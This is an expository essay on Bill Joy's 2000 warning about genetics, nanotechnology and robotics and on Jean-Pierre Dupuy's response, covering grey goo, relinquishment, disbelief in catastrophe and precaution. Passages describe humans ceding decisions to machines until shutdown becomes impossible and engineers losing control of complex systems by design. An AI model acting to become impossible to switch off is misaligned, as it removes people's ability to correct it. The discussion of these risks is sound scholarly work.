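# Jean-Pierre Dupuy's response to Bill Joy's "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us"

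## Joy's warning of April 2000 and the first replies

In April 2000, the technology magazine *Wired* published a long essay by Bill Joy, an American computer scientist who co-founded the computer company Sun Microsystems and was then its chief scientist. *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000) warned that research in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, which Joy abbreviated as GNR, could end the human species. Nanotechnology is engineering at the scale of atoms and molecules, and Joy included intelligent machines under robotics. He proposed that scientists give up the most dangerous lines of work, which he called relinquishment. The French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy later cited Joy as a credible witness, though the danger Dupuy saw was not that machines would run out of control. Dupuy has worked for more than two decades on a problem Joy also ran into: people can know that a catastrophe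 threatens and still do nothing about it.

Joy's standing gave the essay much of its force. He had written the Berkeley version of the Unix operating system as a graduate student, helped create the programming language Java, and co-chaired a presidential commission on information technology. In a news report of 13 March, Markoff (2000) wrote that such warnings had typically come from social critics or scientists outside the mainstream.

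### The argument of the essay

Joy dated his unease to a conversation in a hotel bar after a conference in the autumn of 1998. He was sitting with John Searle, a Berkeley philosopher who studies consciousness, when the inventor Ray Kurzweil joined them. Kurzweil argued that technical progress would accelerate until humans became robots or merged with them, and Searle objected that robots could not be conscious. Joy had always considered such talk science fiction, but now someone he respected was presenting it as a near-term prospect. Kurzweil gave him part of a forthcoming book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. One passage describes how people might gradually hand their decisions to machines, because the machines decide better, until switching them off would amount to suicide. The reader learns only on the next page that the passage is by Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", whose bombs killed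 three people and gravely injured a friend of Joy's. Joy thought Kaczynski was criminally insane but found some merit in his reasoning.

He also had a technical reason for changing his mind. Until 1999 he had expected the exponential improvement of computer chips to reach physical limits around 2010. Then a physicist told him that circuits made of individual molecules had become practical, and Joy concluded that the improvement could continue for another thirty years. He expected machines in 2030 to be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, which he thought would be enough for an intelligent robot. Joy's *Technology and Humanity Reach A Crossroads* (2000) is the text of a short talk he gave on these matters to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences in October 1999. The *Wired* essay is an expanded version.

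The essay centres on a comparison between genetics, nanotechnology and robotics (GNR) and the weapons of the twentieth century. Building a nuclear weapon took practically unobtainable raw materials and closely guarded government information. Biological and chemical weapons programmes tended to require large-scale activity. All three were largely military technologies developed in government laboratories. Companies, by contrast, develop GNR for profit, and using it requires only knowledge, not large facilities or rare materials. Joy therefore wrote of "knowledge-enabled mass destruction", and he expected the power to commit it to pass from states to small groups and even individuals.

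Wide access is more dangerous when the technology can self-replicate, meaning that an organism, machine or program can make copies of itself that can copy themselves in turn. A bomb explodes once, but a replicator that escapes goes on multiplying without further help from whoever released it. In Walker's *An Interview with Bill Joy*, which appeared the same year, Joy used influenza as an example. One person sneezes, another catches the virus, and the virus uses the second person's body to make more of itself. In genetics he feared an engineered plague, and in robotics a species of robots that builds improved copies of itself. He told Walker that he worried less about a megalomaniac out of a James Bond film than about a normal business venture with a disastrous outcome that nobody foresaw.

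### Drexler's arithmetic

Joy relied on Eric Drexler for his account of nanotechnology. Drexler's book *Engines of Creation* (1986) describes "assemblers", machines smaller than a living cell that build objects atom by atom and could also build more assemblers. If such machines got loose and could use whatever they found as raw material, they might consume the living world. Drexler imagined artificial "bacteria" that reduce the biosphere to dust within days. Nanotechnologists call this imagined accident grey goo. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler founded to prepare society for nanotechnology, suggests "global ecophagy" as the more proper name.

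How quickly could it happen? Drexler worked out an example, which Freitas and Merkle (2004) quote in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*. He put the parts of a replicator at less than 150 million atoms and then allowed it a billion, to leave a wide margin for error. If it places a million atoms per second, one copy takes 1,000 seconds, a little over a quarter of an hour, which is about what a bacterium needs under good conditions. Ten hours contain 36 such intervals. A single machine working alone would produce 36 copies in that time. But each copy starts building as soon as it is complete, so the population doubles in every interval, and after ten hours it stands at

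2³⁶ = 68,719,476,736,

or about 69 billion machines. They would still be hard to see. If the atoms are carbon, the whole population weighs little more than a milligram. Another thirty doublings, which take a bit over eight hours, bring it past a ton, and this agrees with Drexler's remark that the machines would weigh a ton in less than a day. Anyone who noticed the problem at the milligram stage would have one working day left.

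The calculation assumes that the last of the 69 billion machines finds the right molecules and enough power as easily as the first did, and that copying never slows. Drexler wrote that assemblers need materials, energy and instructions, and his replicator floats in a bottle of chemicals, so growth stops when the chemicals run out. To become grey goo, the machines would also have to extract materials and energy from soil, water and living things. Joy expected the breakthrough to assemblers within twenty years, but he did not distinguish a machine that works in a supplied vat from one that can live in the wild, which is much harder to build.

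Drexler himself later tried to calm the fear of runaway replicators. Foresight Institute's *Nanotechnology Pioneer Calms Fears of Runaway Replicators* (2004) announced "Safe Exponential Manufacturing", a paper he wrote with Chris Phoenix. According to *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004), Drexler now held that large-scale molecular manufacturing does not need self-replicating machines, though the laws of physics still allow runaway ones. If he is right, an industrial accident is much less likely, but someone could still try to build a replicator deliberately.

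### Relinquishment

Joy arrived at his remedy by ruling out the alternatives. Some people proposed leaving the Earth, but most of humanity would stay behind, and the danger might follow those who left. Drexler had proposed an active shield of nanomachines, a sort of immune system for the biosphere. Joy answered that nothing could prevent such a shield from attacking the biosphere itself, as in an autoimmune disease. He told Walker that a defence against engineered viruses would have to stop every one, including those nobody had yet seen.

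The remaining option was to limit the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. Joy's precedent was the unilateral American decision to abandon biological weapons, made on the reasoning that they take enormous effort to create but that rogue states and terrorists could then easily copy them. International conventions on biological weapons (1972) and chemical weapons (1993) followed. Joy wanted a comparable inspection system for GNR. He also wanted scientists to adopt a code of conduct modeled on the Hippocratic oath and to have the courage to blow the whistle on colleagues.

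Joy acknowledged that verification would be difficult. Nuclear research had split fairly well into civilian and military parts, and inspectors could measure radioactivity. GNR does not split in this way, so inspectors would have to examine commercial secrets and private lives on an unprecedented scale. The analogy with biological weapons is weakest here, because governments that renounced those weapons were not asking a whole industry to give up its products. Joy told Markoff that he doubted whether anyone could rein in commercial development. A few months later, in the French newspaper *Libération*, Joy (2000) offered a more modest list: the oath, a public debate, expensive compulsory insurance for companies that use dangerous techniques, and secure laboratories under international control for work on diseases such as smallpox. He reserved outright prohibition for a few technologies, including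 "unlimited" nanotechnology.

### Kurzweil, and Brown and Duguid

Kurzweil, whose optimism had set Joy thinking, agreed with much of the essay. In *Promise and Peril* (2000), he wrote that he shared the concern about self-replicating technologies and often ended up defending Joy against people who thought them impossible. But he thought Joy's remedy was too broad. Nanotechnology, he argued, is where a general trend towards miniaturisation leads, and many groups are approaching it with different aims, so no one could cancel it like a single project. A ban on the whole field would deprive patients of treatments and drive the work underground, where the least responsible practitioners, such as terrorists, would have a monopoly on the expertise.

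Kurzweil argued instead for "fine-grained" relinquishment, in which researchers renounce only narrowly defined things. Under a guideline proposed by the Foresight Institute, for instance, they would not develop machines that can replicate in a natural environment. They could also renounce replicators that carry their own instructions for replication. The nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle designed a "broadcast architecture" in which replicators must fetch those instructions from a secure central server, so that its operators can stop the copying. This cuts off one of the three supplies on Drexler's list. But the design restrains only builders who adopt it, and to deal with the others Kurzweil counted on regulators, police surveillance and technical defences. He took some comfort from computer viruses, whose damage he put at well under a tenth of one percent of the benefit of the computers and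 networks they infect.

John Seely Brown, chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid, a social researcher at Berkeley, accused Joy of tunnel vision in *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists* (2000). They argued that he projected each technology forward in a straight line and left out the governments, courts, markets and protest movements that change its course. *Don't Count Society Out* (2001) made the argument at greater length. Brown and Duguid recalled that as late as 1974, nuclear experts had forecast some 4,000 American power plants by the end of the century, but the actual number was about 100. Genetically modified crops had looked unstoppable in the late 1990s, until boycotts, lawsuits and regulators left what one supporter called a dead business.

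Brown and Duguid addressed replication by going back to the economist Thomas Malthus, who had argued that population grows geometrically and food only arithmetically. By his figures, the population would have multiplied by 256 by 2000, but it had grown about sixfold, and food production had kept pace. They argued that every replicator depends on an environment, which people can change, as they did with sanitary codes and the tracking of infectious disease. Artificial replicators, they added, would at first be fragile and survive only under controlled conditions, which would give their makers some control over them.

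This is a good answer to anyone who reads Drexler's doubling as a forecast, but a weaker one to Joy, who worried about how much time society would have to respond. Farming and family size adjusted to Malthus's problem over generations, and opponents of nuclear power had decades. Joy thought that the breakthrough to uncontrolled replication could come suddenly, and that a society that does the right thing only after trying everything else may lose the chance to do it. Brown and Duguid were also very confident about the limits of intelligent machines. They cited a conference where robotics experts rated the possibility that robots would eventually displace human beings at zero on a scale of zero to five. They also thought computer science was almost as far as ever from the linguistic competence of a five-year-old, a judgement that language models have since proved wrong.

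Brown and Duguid suggested that Malthus and Joy belong among the "self-unfulfilling" prophets, whose warnings lead society to act and so prevent the predicted disaster. They hoped that Joy would turn out wrong in this way, and they took it for granted that his warning would prompt action.

Joy complained in the essay that people who knew of the dangers stayed silent or told him that experts had written about all this before. When Reiss (2003) asked him in *Hope Is a Lousy Defense* whether the criticisms had affected him, he said that they hadn't really, that very few were well considered, and that people did not seem to want to spend much time on the subject. He stood by everything he had written. He had drafted two books to follow the essay but was holding back the second because he was not satisfied with the remedies it was to contain. He feared that a serious discussion would not come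 before "a really big accident, and maybe not even then".

Two years later, when scientists published the reconstructed genome of the 1918 influenza virus, he and Kurzweil protested together in the *New York Times* that the scientists had released the design of a weapon of mass destruction. They added, in the extract in Boing Boing (2005), that this weapon requires no plutonium or enriched uranium. They asked for international agreements to limit such publications and, in a passage that the Foresight Institute reproduced, for a new Manhattan Project to develop defences against biological viruses. In 2000 Joy had dismissed shields, arguing that they were either unachievable or as dangerous as the threat. By 2005 he was asking for narrow limits and a large defensive effort, which is close to what Kurzweil had recommended when arguing against him.

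### Jean-Pierre Dupuy

Dupuy, born in 1941, trained as an engineer at the École Polytechnique and the École des Mines, two of the French state's elite engineering schools. In 1982 he co-founded a centre for cognitive science and epistemology at the Polytechnique, where he taught social and political philosophy and the ethics of science and technology until 2006. He has also held a post at Stanford University. His *Aux origines des sciences cognitives* (1994) is a history of cybernetics, the mid-twentieth-century study of control and communication in machines and living things, from which cognitive science partly grew. He therefore knew the intellectual origins of Joy's technologies well before he wrote about their dangers. In 2002 he published *Pour un catastrophisme éclairé: Quand l'impossible est certain* (roughly "For an Enlightened Doomsaying: When the Impossible Is Certain"), in which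 he proposed that people treat a catastrophe as a fixed part of the future so that they will act to avoid it.

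## Why Dupuy thinks warnings of catastrophe do not lead to action, 2002 to 2007

Dupuy wrote the 2002 book in the aftermath of the attacks of 11 September 2001. He argues that people who have every reason to know that a catastrophe is coming still do not believe it. The book's proposal responds to this difficulty, which he thinks other writers on risk have missed. If he is right, more evidence of the danger will not lead people to act. Childs (2025), in *Making Catastrophe ‘Possible’*, a review of the English translation, lists the chapter on this, "Knowing Is Not Believing", under the limits of economic rationality. Economists usually assume that informed people act on what they know.

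In *Principe de précaution et catastrophisme éclairé* (2003), a summary of the book's argument, Dupuy argues that before anyone spoke of precaution, governments waited for the disasters they knew about instead of trying to prevent them, as if only the arrival of a catastrophe could justify predicting it. He compares this with the philosopher Henri Bergson's memory of the years before 1914, when war with Germany seemed to him both probable and impossible. When Germany declared war, Bergson marvelled at how easily something so enormous had become real.

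Dupuy takes seriously the idea that someone can know a thing without believing it. Philosophers usually reject this idea. The textbook *Inferring and Explaining* makes belief the first condition of knowledge, though it admits that people talk otherwise, for instance about a man who knows that his lover is unfaithful but can't bring himself to believe it. Dupuy developed the idea with Alexei Grinbaum, a colleague at the École Polytechnique, in two 2005 papers with the main title *Living with Uncertainty*, one about nanotechnology and the other making much the same argument about climate change. In the climate paper, they describe beliefs as convictions on which people act. Someone may therefore accept the evidence of a coming catastrophe, give the right answer when asked, and still live as though nothing were coming.

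If belief is defined as whatever people act on, then everyone who fails to act is a disbeliever by definition, and disbelief cannot explain the failure. Dupuy and Grinbaum therefore need a cause of disbelief that they can identify independently of the failure to act.

### From a singular event to paralysis

Dupuy and Grinbaum find the barrier to action in the way people make decisions. People compare a new situation with earlier ones, but a new kind of catastrophe has no earlier case to compare it with. People also avoid choices about which they have no information. Dupuy and Grinbaum imagine someone who can choose something fairly bad, something unknown, or nothing at all. Most people, they argue, will do nothing. They will choose only when doing nothing is no longer an option, and then they may well prefer the fairly bad thing to the unknown one. Dupuy and Grinbaum concede that people sometimes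 see a catastrophe coming and adjust, so the barrier "is not absolute".

Dupuy and Grinbaum cite an experiment by the psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby to show how much people depend on experience. In the experiment, a disease affects one person in 1,000, and a test for it gives a false positive 5% of the time. When asked how likely it is that someone who tests positive is ill, most respondents, including doctors, said 95%. The correct answer is about 2%, because in a group of 1,000 people, one sick person and about 50 healthy people test positive, so only one in 51 of those who test positive is ill. Most people solved the problem easily when the experimenters stated it in numbers of people. If the mind works best with frequencies, it will have trouble with an event that has never happened.

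The next step in the argument is that people avoid choices about which they have no information. The evidence for this is a bet that Daniel Ellsberg devised in 1961. Urn A contains 10 red balls and 10 black ones. Urn B contains 20 red and black balls in an unknown proportion. A player picks an urn, names a colour and wins a prize if a ball drawn at random from that urn is that colour.

In Leonard Savage's version of expected-utility theory, published in the 1950s, a player who does not know the odds should use her own degree of belief as a probability. Let *p* be her probability that a ball from urn B is red. She will name red if *p* is above ½ and black if it is below, so her chance of winning with urn B is the larger of *p* and 1 − *p*. This is never less than ½, her chance with urn A, so she never has a reason to pay extra for urn A. Suppose the prize is $100 and she expects about 12 of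 the 20 balls in urn B to be red. Then a bet on red from urn B is worth $60 on average, and any bet on urn A is worth $50. If she has no reason to favour either colour, both urns are worth $50 and she can pick either.

Ellsberg put the problem to a group of leading economists and found evidence that they strictly preferred urn A. No value of *p* can justify this preference. A player who prefers urn A to a bet on red from urn B must think that *p* is less than ½. If she also prefers it to a bet on black, she must think that 1 − *p* is less than ½, so that *p* is more than ½. Dupuy and Grinbaum attribute her preference to an "aversion to not knowing". They slightly overstate the case when they write that the theory requires choosing urn B, since it permits either urn when *p* is exactly ½, but they are right that the strict preference for urn A conflicts with it.

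Ellsberg's bet is weak evidence about why people fail to act before a catastrophe. Every player has to bet, as Dupuy and Grinbaum acknowledge, so the results don't show what people do when they can walk away. More seriously, doing nothing about a catastrophe is not like choosing urn A. Someone who ignores a warning of an engineered plague faces consequences that nobody has experienced. People who dislike the unknown should prefer to pay for prevention, whose costs they can at least estimate. Inaction feels safe only to someone who expects tomorrow to be much like today, and that expectation is the disbelief Dupuy and Grinbaum set out to explain.

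Urn B also represents only part of the problem, the missing odds. *The Anatomy of Ignorance* distinguishes uncertainty, in which people know the possible outcomes but not their odds, from ignorance, in which they have not even thought of the outcomes. Ellsberg's players are uncertain. People who hear a warning are not wholly ignorant, since someone has described the catastrophe to them, but they lack both the odds and any experience of what it would be like.

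The climate paper has better support in the work of the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky. They found that people are reluctant to think through a tree of possible events because they would have to briefly treat as true something that may turn out to be false, which is especially hard when another branch is available. Dupuy and Grinbaum argue that when experts present the future as a set of scenarios, as they commonly do, they encourage their audience to turn away from the catastrophe towards some other possibility. This explanation does not depend on the odds being unknown.

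Dupuy and Grinbaum's evidence from actual disasters is thin. They quote two studies. One, on floods in India, found a "distinct attitude of indifference towards the warnings" despite timely forecasts. The other, on the November 1985 eruption of the Colombian volcano Nevado del Ruiz, examined why mudflows had surprised so many people despite accurate risk assessments and a public education effort. Both cases show that information may not be enough. But floods recur, so a lack of experience can hardly explain the indifference in India. The people in that study were squatters on the bed of the river Yamuna, who may have had nowhere else to go.

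Dupuy also gives a philosophical explanation in *Rational Choice before the Apocalypse*. He argues that people infer from their free will that the future is not yet real. On this reasoning, if John is free to choose whether to pay his debt tomorrow, the statement that he will pay it is neither true nor false today. A future that is not yet real contains nothing to know or fear, and so "we do not believe what we know". Dupuy considers the inference a fallacy, and his remedy, which treats the future as fixed, builds on that criticism. The explanation is doubtful as psychology, because people who think the future is open still insure their houses and save for old age.

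### Fleming's inverse principle

The English researcher David Fleming suggested a simpler cause in 1996. His "inverse principle of risk evaluation" holds that a community's readiness to recognise a risk depends on how far it thinks solutions exist. According to Fleming, people look for a remedy before they judge the danger, and if they see no remedy they conclude that there is no danger. Dupuy and Grinbaum add that a community flatly denies a risk if dealing with it would require a leap into a radically unknown way of life. Dupuy had made a similar point in 2003, arguing that people do not believe the catastrophe lies ahead because giving up what they have learned to regard as progress would have such enormous consequences.

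Dupuy and Grinbaum treat Fleming's principle as support for their own account, but the two make different predictions. On their account, people disbelieve in an event because it is singular, so a workable remedy should make no difference, since the event remains as unfamiliar as before. If Fleming is right, such a remedy should make people more willing to admit the danger, even without new evidence of it. Dupuy and Grinbaum say that Fleming relied on numerous examples, but they do not describe them or test one explanation against the other.

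It is also unclear whether people can't believe warnings of catastrophe or don't want to. *Tenir l'impossible pour certain*, Delannoy's review of the 2002 book, connects Dupuy with what the French writer Alfred Sauvy called "the refusal to see". Refusal fits Fleming's principle well, since people have a motive to deny a danger that would end their way of life, but it fits less well with what Dupuy and Grinbaum call an "impossibility of believing".

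### Precaution and cost-benefit analysis

Dupuy's main objection to the precautionary principle comes from his view of belief. Under the principle, as a French environmental law of 1995 states it, a lack of scientific certainty must not delay "effective and proportionate" measures to prevent grave and irreversible damage, at an economically acceptable cost. Dupuy thinks governments hesitate because they do not believe what scientists tell them, not because scientists are unsure, as this wording suggests. In 2003 he wrote that there was little or no uncertainty, and that it was at most an alibi. With Grinbaum he made the milder claim that disbelief is at least as important an obstacle as uncertainty.

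The word "alibi" weakens his case. If governments use uncertainty as an excuse, a rule that forbids the excuse is useful, even if it does not make anyone believe in the catastrophe. The principle defines what can justify a measure, and it can do that without explaining why people are slow to act.

Dupuy also objects that precaution turns into ordinary cost-benefit analysis. In 1921 the economists John Maynard Keynes and Frank Knight separately distinguished risk, where probabilities can be based on observed frequencies, from uncertainty, where they cannot. Savage's method removes the distinction, because anyone without a frequency can use a personal probability instead. An official can then multiply each possible loss by its probability and compare the total with the cost of prevention, as for a familiar risk.

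Dupuy thinks this calculation fails for systems with tipping points. An ecosystem can absorb a lot of damage, then collapse abruptly when it crosses a threshold. Far from the threshold, the damage seems harmless, so the analyst recommends carrying on. Near it, the calculation is pointless because people must avoid crossing it, whatever they must give up. Dupuy adds that nobody knows where the thresholds are, and that more research may not help because it sometimes reveals complications that leave decision-makers less certain. Officials also can't apply a rule about uncertainty unless they realise they are uncertain.

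These are good reasons to distrust a precise figure, but they don't show that people can avoid weighing costs. An economist can give an unknown threshold a probability, even a rough one, and attach a very large loss to crossing it. "At any cost" is also poor guidance when prevention itself does harm, which was part of Kurzweil's objection to Joy.

Dupuy also objects that a calculation of probabilities leaves out what philosophers call moral luck, where people judge an act partly by how it turns out. If two thirds of the balls in an urn are black, it is right to bet on black, even if a white ball then comes out. But if a man drives home drunk and skids over a pedestrian crossing, people judge him much more harshly if he kills a child than if the crossing was empty, although he drove in the same way. Dupuy thinks humanity's choice of technologies is more like the drive than the bet, because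 later generations will judge it by what happened.

Sandin, Peterson and colleagues, in *Five charges against the precautionary principle*, defend the principle against the complaints that it is ill-defined, that it is absolutist, that it is a value judgement, that it increases risk-taking, and that it marginalises science. Dupuy also complains that it is ill-defined, asking what measure could be proportionate to an unknown damage. His charge that it misidentifies the obstacle to action is not among the five.

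### The technological race

In 2007 Dupuy gave a different explanation for why warnings have little effect. He criticised writers on the ethics of nanotechnology for reducing ethics to risk management. Nanotechnology may endanger health, the environment and privacy, but the greatest risk for any country, he wrote, is falling behind in a scientific, industrial and military race that has already begun. Once ethics is a matter of comparing risks, this one outweighs the others, and critics of the technology lose credibility before the discussion starts. An official French report he had co-written, *Les nanotechnologies* (Dupuy and Roure, 2004), opens with a similar concern, the need for ambitious research programmes to stimulate employment and competitiveness.

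A race to develop a technology can keep people from acting on a warning even if they fully believe it. Suppose two countries both expect the technology to end in disaster. Each knows that if it stops alone, the other will continue, so it will lose its position and remain in almost as much danger, and therefore neither stops. Making the catastrophe more credible would not be enough to stop them, though it might help them reach an agreement that each could verify.

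Dupuy and Grinbaum describe a psychological effect that could make the nanotechnology race harder to stop. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman offered people a choice between a sure $30 and an 80% chance of $45. The gamble is worth $36 on average, but 78% took the sure money. When the choice was between a 25% chance of $30 and a 20% chance of $45, 58% preferred the larger prize. They then presented these same odds as a two-stage game. Players had a 25% chance of reaching the second stage, where they would get either a sure $30 or an 80% chance of $45, and they had to choose in advance. This time 74% chose the $30, although it was sure only if they reached the second stage. Dupuy and Grinbaum see the same effect in climate policy, where a strong economy looks like a sure asset if disaster strikes, while slower growth only makes disaster less likely. A lead in nanotechnology could appeal to governments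 for the same reason.

Other explanations for inaction do not depend on disbelief either. In *More or less precaution?*, a chapter in a European Environment Agency collection of case studies, Gee writes that societies have a limited capacity to prevent disasters, especially when powerful economic and political interests oppose action. People with such interests may understand the danger well. Dupuy himself says that experts informed successive governments in vain, because politicians look only a few years ahead and no further than their own borders. He adds that the experts did not address the public for fear of causing panic. If so, part of the public never had the knowledge it supposedly disbelieved.

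The climate paper sets aside people who think the catastrophe unlikely, since it takes the danger as given and addresses readers who already accept it. In *Ce ne sera pas un bang, mais un long gémissement* (2022), Dupuy examined a case in which people have more and more objective reason to think a collapse is distant as it gets closer. They would be following their evidence even though they were wrong about the future.

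Dupuy does not apply his theory to Joy's readers, but it can be extended to some of them. Joy was forecasting machines that did not exist, so his readers could not know that the catastrophe was coming the way climate scientists know that the planet is warming. Brown and Duguid disagreed with him about the odds. Kurzweil accepted much of the danger, but his worry about who would continue the work after a ban is closer to the argument from competition. The theory best fits the people who told Joy that experts had already written about all this, and who did nothing about it. Fleming's principle suggests that Joy also had little effect because he asked readers to accept the danger together with a remedy, relinquishment, that he himself doubted anyone could impose on industry.

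## What Dupuy said about Joy and self-replicating machines, 2004 to 2008

Dupuy wrote little about Joy. He mentions him in at least three texts, each time in a sentence or two, without examining his argument. He cites Joy as someone who warned of the danger. Dupuy's views on self-replicating machines appear in other passages, which do not mention Joy.

### Joy as a witness

Dupuy named Joy in a lecture in Poitiers in November 2003, published in the European Commission's *Nanotechnologies* (2004), a report on a workshop about risks. He was answering the philosopher Dominique Lecourt, who had placed him among the "bio-catastrophists". According to Dupuy, Lecourt accused this camp of hating science and, in extreme cases, of resorting to terrorism, and devoted an appendix to Theodore Kaczynski. Dupuy replied that eminent scientists had been raising the alarm since Hiroshima, with good reason.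 His first example was Martin Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal, whose book *Our Final Hour* (2003) gave humanity an even chance of surviving the century. He then cited Joy, whom he described as one of the most brilliant American computer scientists, followed by an atmospheric chemist, the scientists behind the Doomsday Clock and the French president. Nobody could easily call such people enemies of science. Dupuy did not mention that Joy partly agreed with Kaczynski, which would have helped Lecourt's argument.

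The next part of the lecture, "Why we need the future", reverses Joy's title. Dupuy writes that the future may not need us, but we need the future, because it gives meaning to everything we do. He doesn't name Joy, though he had translated Joy's title a page earlier. Dupuy moves from Joy's question of whether humanity will survive to the question of what people owe to later generations. John Rawls's theory of justice rests on reciprocity, and people who are not yet born can give nothing back. Dupuy answers that the living do receive something from the future. He argues that if humanity destroyed itself, the whole human adventure would lose its meaning in retrospect, so the loss would also fall on those who had already lived.

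In February 2004, Dupuy (2004) published an article on how to evaluate nanotechnology in the French engineering journal *Annales des Mines*. He asks how science and technology became so "risky" that some leading scientists, identified in a footnote as Joy and Rees, consider them the main threat to human survival. Citing them lends the question credibility, but his main argument is that risks are only one kind of effect among many, and neither the most important nor the most interesting.

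Dupuy can write this in an article that cites a warning of extinction because he is using "risk" in a narrow sense. A risk in this sense needs a possible harm, a likelihood, and a population whose preferences measure how bad the harm is. The American National Science Foundation (NSF) had promised a change of civilisation from what it called NBIC convergence, the merging of nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science. Nobody can say whether such a change would be good or bad, how likely it is, or how to add up its effects on everyone. Extinction, however, is plainly a harm and would affect everybody, so only its likelihood is hard to state. The danger Joy describes is therefore much closer to an ordinary risk than are the effects that interest Dupuy most, and Dupuy's thesis gives no reason to rank it below them.

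Dupuy again mentions Joy just after Rees in "Rational Choice before the Apocalypse", a later paper in the journal *Anthropoetics*, this time calling him "anything but an irresponsible leftist". He says that even readers less pessimistic than these two scientists must accept that the present way of life is doomed, because cheap fossil fuel is running out, much of it lies in unstable regions, and the climate is warming. These reasons do not involve Joy's subject, though Dupuy briefly mentions nanotechnology as a possible way to harness solar energy that would bring new risks.

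Joy's reputation is good evidence that someone can fear these technologies without being hostile to technology. It is weaker evidence that the machines he feared are possible, because he was an expert on software, not nanotechnology.

### Grey goo and the double language of science

In the *Annales des Mines* article, Dupuy writes that anyone who takes Drexler's programme seriously cannot help being frightened by the risks. This describes Joy well. Michael Crichton's novel *Prey* (2002) had made grey goo famous across America, but Dupuy points out that grey goo can frighten only people who believe self-replicating machines are possible. Others can dismiss the danger by denying that possibility.

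Dupuy argues that scientists promise marvels when they want money, then become modest when critics take the promises seriously and ask about risks. He calls this a "double language". Scientists say that the genome contains the essence of a living being, but also that DNA is only a molecule like any other. They say that genetically modified crops will end world hunger, but also that people have practised genetic engineering since the Neolithic. The NSF's 2002 report on convergence promised world peace, inexhaustible energy and perhaps a humanity joined into a single "brain".

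Dupuy's best example is Michel Lannoo, a physicist who headed a department of the CNRS, the French national research organisation. In 2002 Lannoo said that Drexler had influenced him greatly and that he had bought 25 copies of *Engines of Creation* so that every member of his laboratory could read it. Dupuy reports that two years later it was fashionable among French promoters of nanotechnology to mock Drexler as not serious. The example would be stronger if Lannoo had joined in the mockery, because a community can seem to contradict itself simply because some of its members are enthusiasts and others are sceptics.

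Richard Smalley, for instance, promoted nanotechnology but openly rejected Drexler's version of it. Smalley shared a Nobel Prize for discovering the fullerenes, a family of carbon molecules. In a published exchange in December 2003, he accused Drexler of scaring children with stories of self-replicating robots. Dupuy summarises their technical dispute in a second paper in the European Commission volume. Smalley argued that a robot cannot make atoms react simply by pushing them together, because a reaction depends on the whole chemical environment. Drexler replied that enzymes, and the ribosomes that build proteins in cells, already do precise chemistry. Smalley agreed but said they do it only in water. Drexler answered that chemistry on dry surfaces in a vacuum can also be flexible, since holding a molecule in place can strongly speed up a reaction.

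Dupuy calls the debate between Drexler and Smalley "a red herring". He argues that molecular manufacturing is clearly feasible once people regard molecular biology as a form of it, and that anyone who sees the cell as a natural machine will expect to be able to tamper with it. This is true, but it does not settle the debate. A bacterium shows that self-replication at this scale is possible in water, with suitable food, but not that engineers could build a dry machine that uses almost anything as raw material. Grey goo depends on such a machine or something like it. The dispute therefore matters a great deal for Joy's fear of assemblers, but hardly at all for his fear of engineered plagues, because viruses already copy themselves.

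In 2007 Dupuy wrote that Drexler seemed to have changed his mind completely and no longer took seriously the idea that had made him famous. But Drexler had only stopped treating self-replicating machines as necessary for molecular manufacturing.

### Loss of control by design

Dupuy could leave open whether assemblers were feasible because his own fear did not depend on them. He and Grinbaum made this argument, without mentioning Joy, in their paper on nanotechnology. They conceded that people may never manufacture machines that replicate as living things do. Dupuy feared that engineers would deliberately set off processes they could not control.

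He traces this ambition to a lecture that the mathematician John von Neumann gave at the California Institute of Technology in 1948. A few years earlier, Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts had studied networks of idealised neurons. Their result implied that such a network can compute any behaviour that can be described fully and unambiguously in a finite number of words. Von Neumann doubted that the most complex behaviours could be described this way. People can say what it takes to recognise two differently drawn figures as triangles, but they may be unable to say what it takes to see visual analogies in general. In that case, the simplest description of the behaviour may be the network that produces it.

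This reverses an engineer's usual order of work, which is to start with a function and design a structure to perform it. If nobody can specify the function in advance, the engineer has to build the structure first and then find out what it does. Von Neumann also conjectured that there is a threshold of complexity below which the degree of organisation can only decrease and above which complexity can grow. He expected that the builders of automata would soon be as helpless before their creations as people are before complex natural phenomena.

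Dupuy combines this with a modern definition, on which a complex process is one whose simplest model is the process itself, so the only way to learn what it will do is to run it. He concludes that the engineers of the future will know they have succeeded when their creations surprise them. Someone who wants to make life must reproduce its ability to produce something radically new, and so cannot know the result beforehand. The sorcerer's apprentice loses control through incompetence, but Dupuy thinks the story needs updating because people will lose control of their creations "neither by error nor by terror" but by design. The phrase echoes the subtitle of Rees's book, which lists terror and error among the threats to humanity. Dupuy cites Rees in support of his argument but corrects him here, and the correction applies equally to Joy.

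Joy feared an accident or a deliberate attack, while Dupuy expected the trouble to come from well-funded researchers doing what they set out to do. Dupuy's argument also did not depend on self-replication, which Joy needed to spread the damage. It required only that a process be complex enough to be unpredictable. Joy gave dates, so events can prove him wrong. Because Dupuy named no machine and no date, his account is much harder to test, though the failure of Drexler's programme does not refute it.

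The laboratory results he cites do not support it well. In December 2003, IBM made memory chips using a plastic that arranges itself into a regular pattern. In the same month, researchers at DuPont and two universities used DNA to sort carbon nanotubes by diameter and electronic properties. A month earlier, scientists in Israel had used DNA as a scaffold for building transistors. These experiments show people gaining control over molecules, because in each case the researchers used self-assembly to get a product they had specified and would have counted a surprise as a failure.

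Better support comes from a remark by the technology writer Kevin Kelly, which Dupuy quotes in *Cybernetics Is An Antihumanism*, an essay published by Metanexus in about 2008. Kelly wrote that the power of a technology is proportional to its "inherent out-of-controlness". Dupuy traces the conflict between control and self-organisation to the founders of cybernetics. Norbert Wiener stood for control and design and von Neumann for self-organisation, and Dupuy argues that nanotechnologists want both. His 2004 article had listed artificial life, genetic algorithms, robotics and distributed artificial intelligence among the fields that already worked in von Neumann's way. Those examples have held up better than nanotechnology, since developers of large language models train a system first and then test it to find out what it can do.

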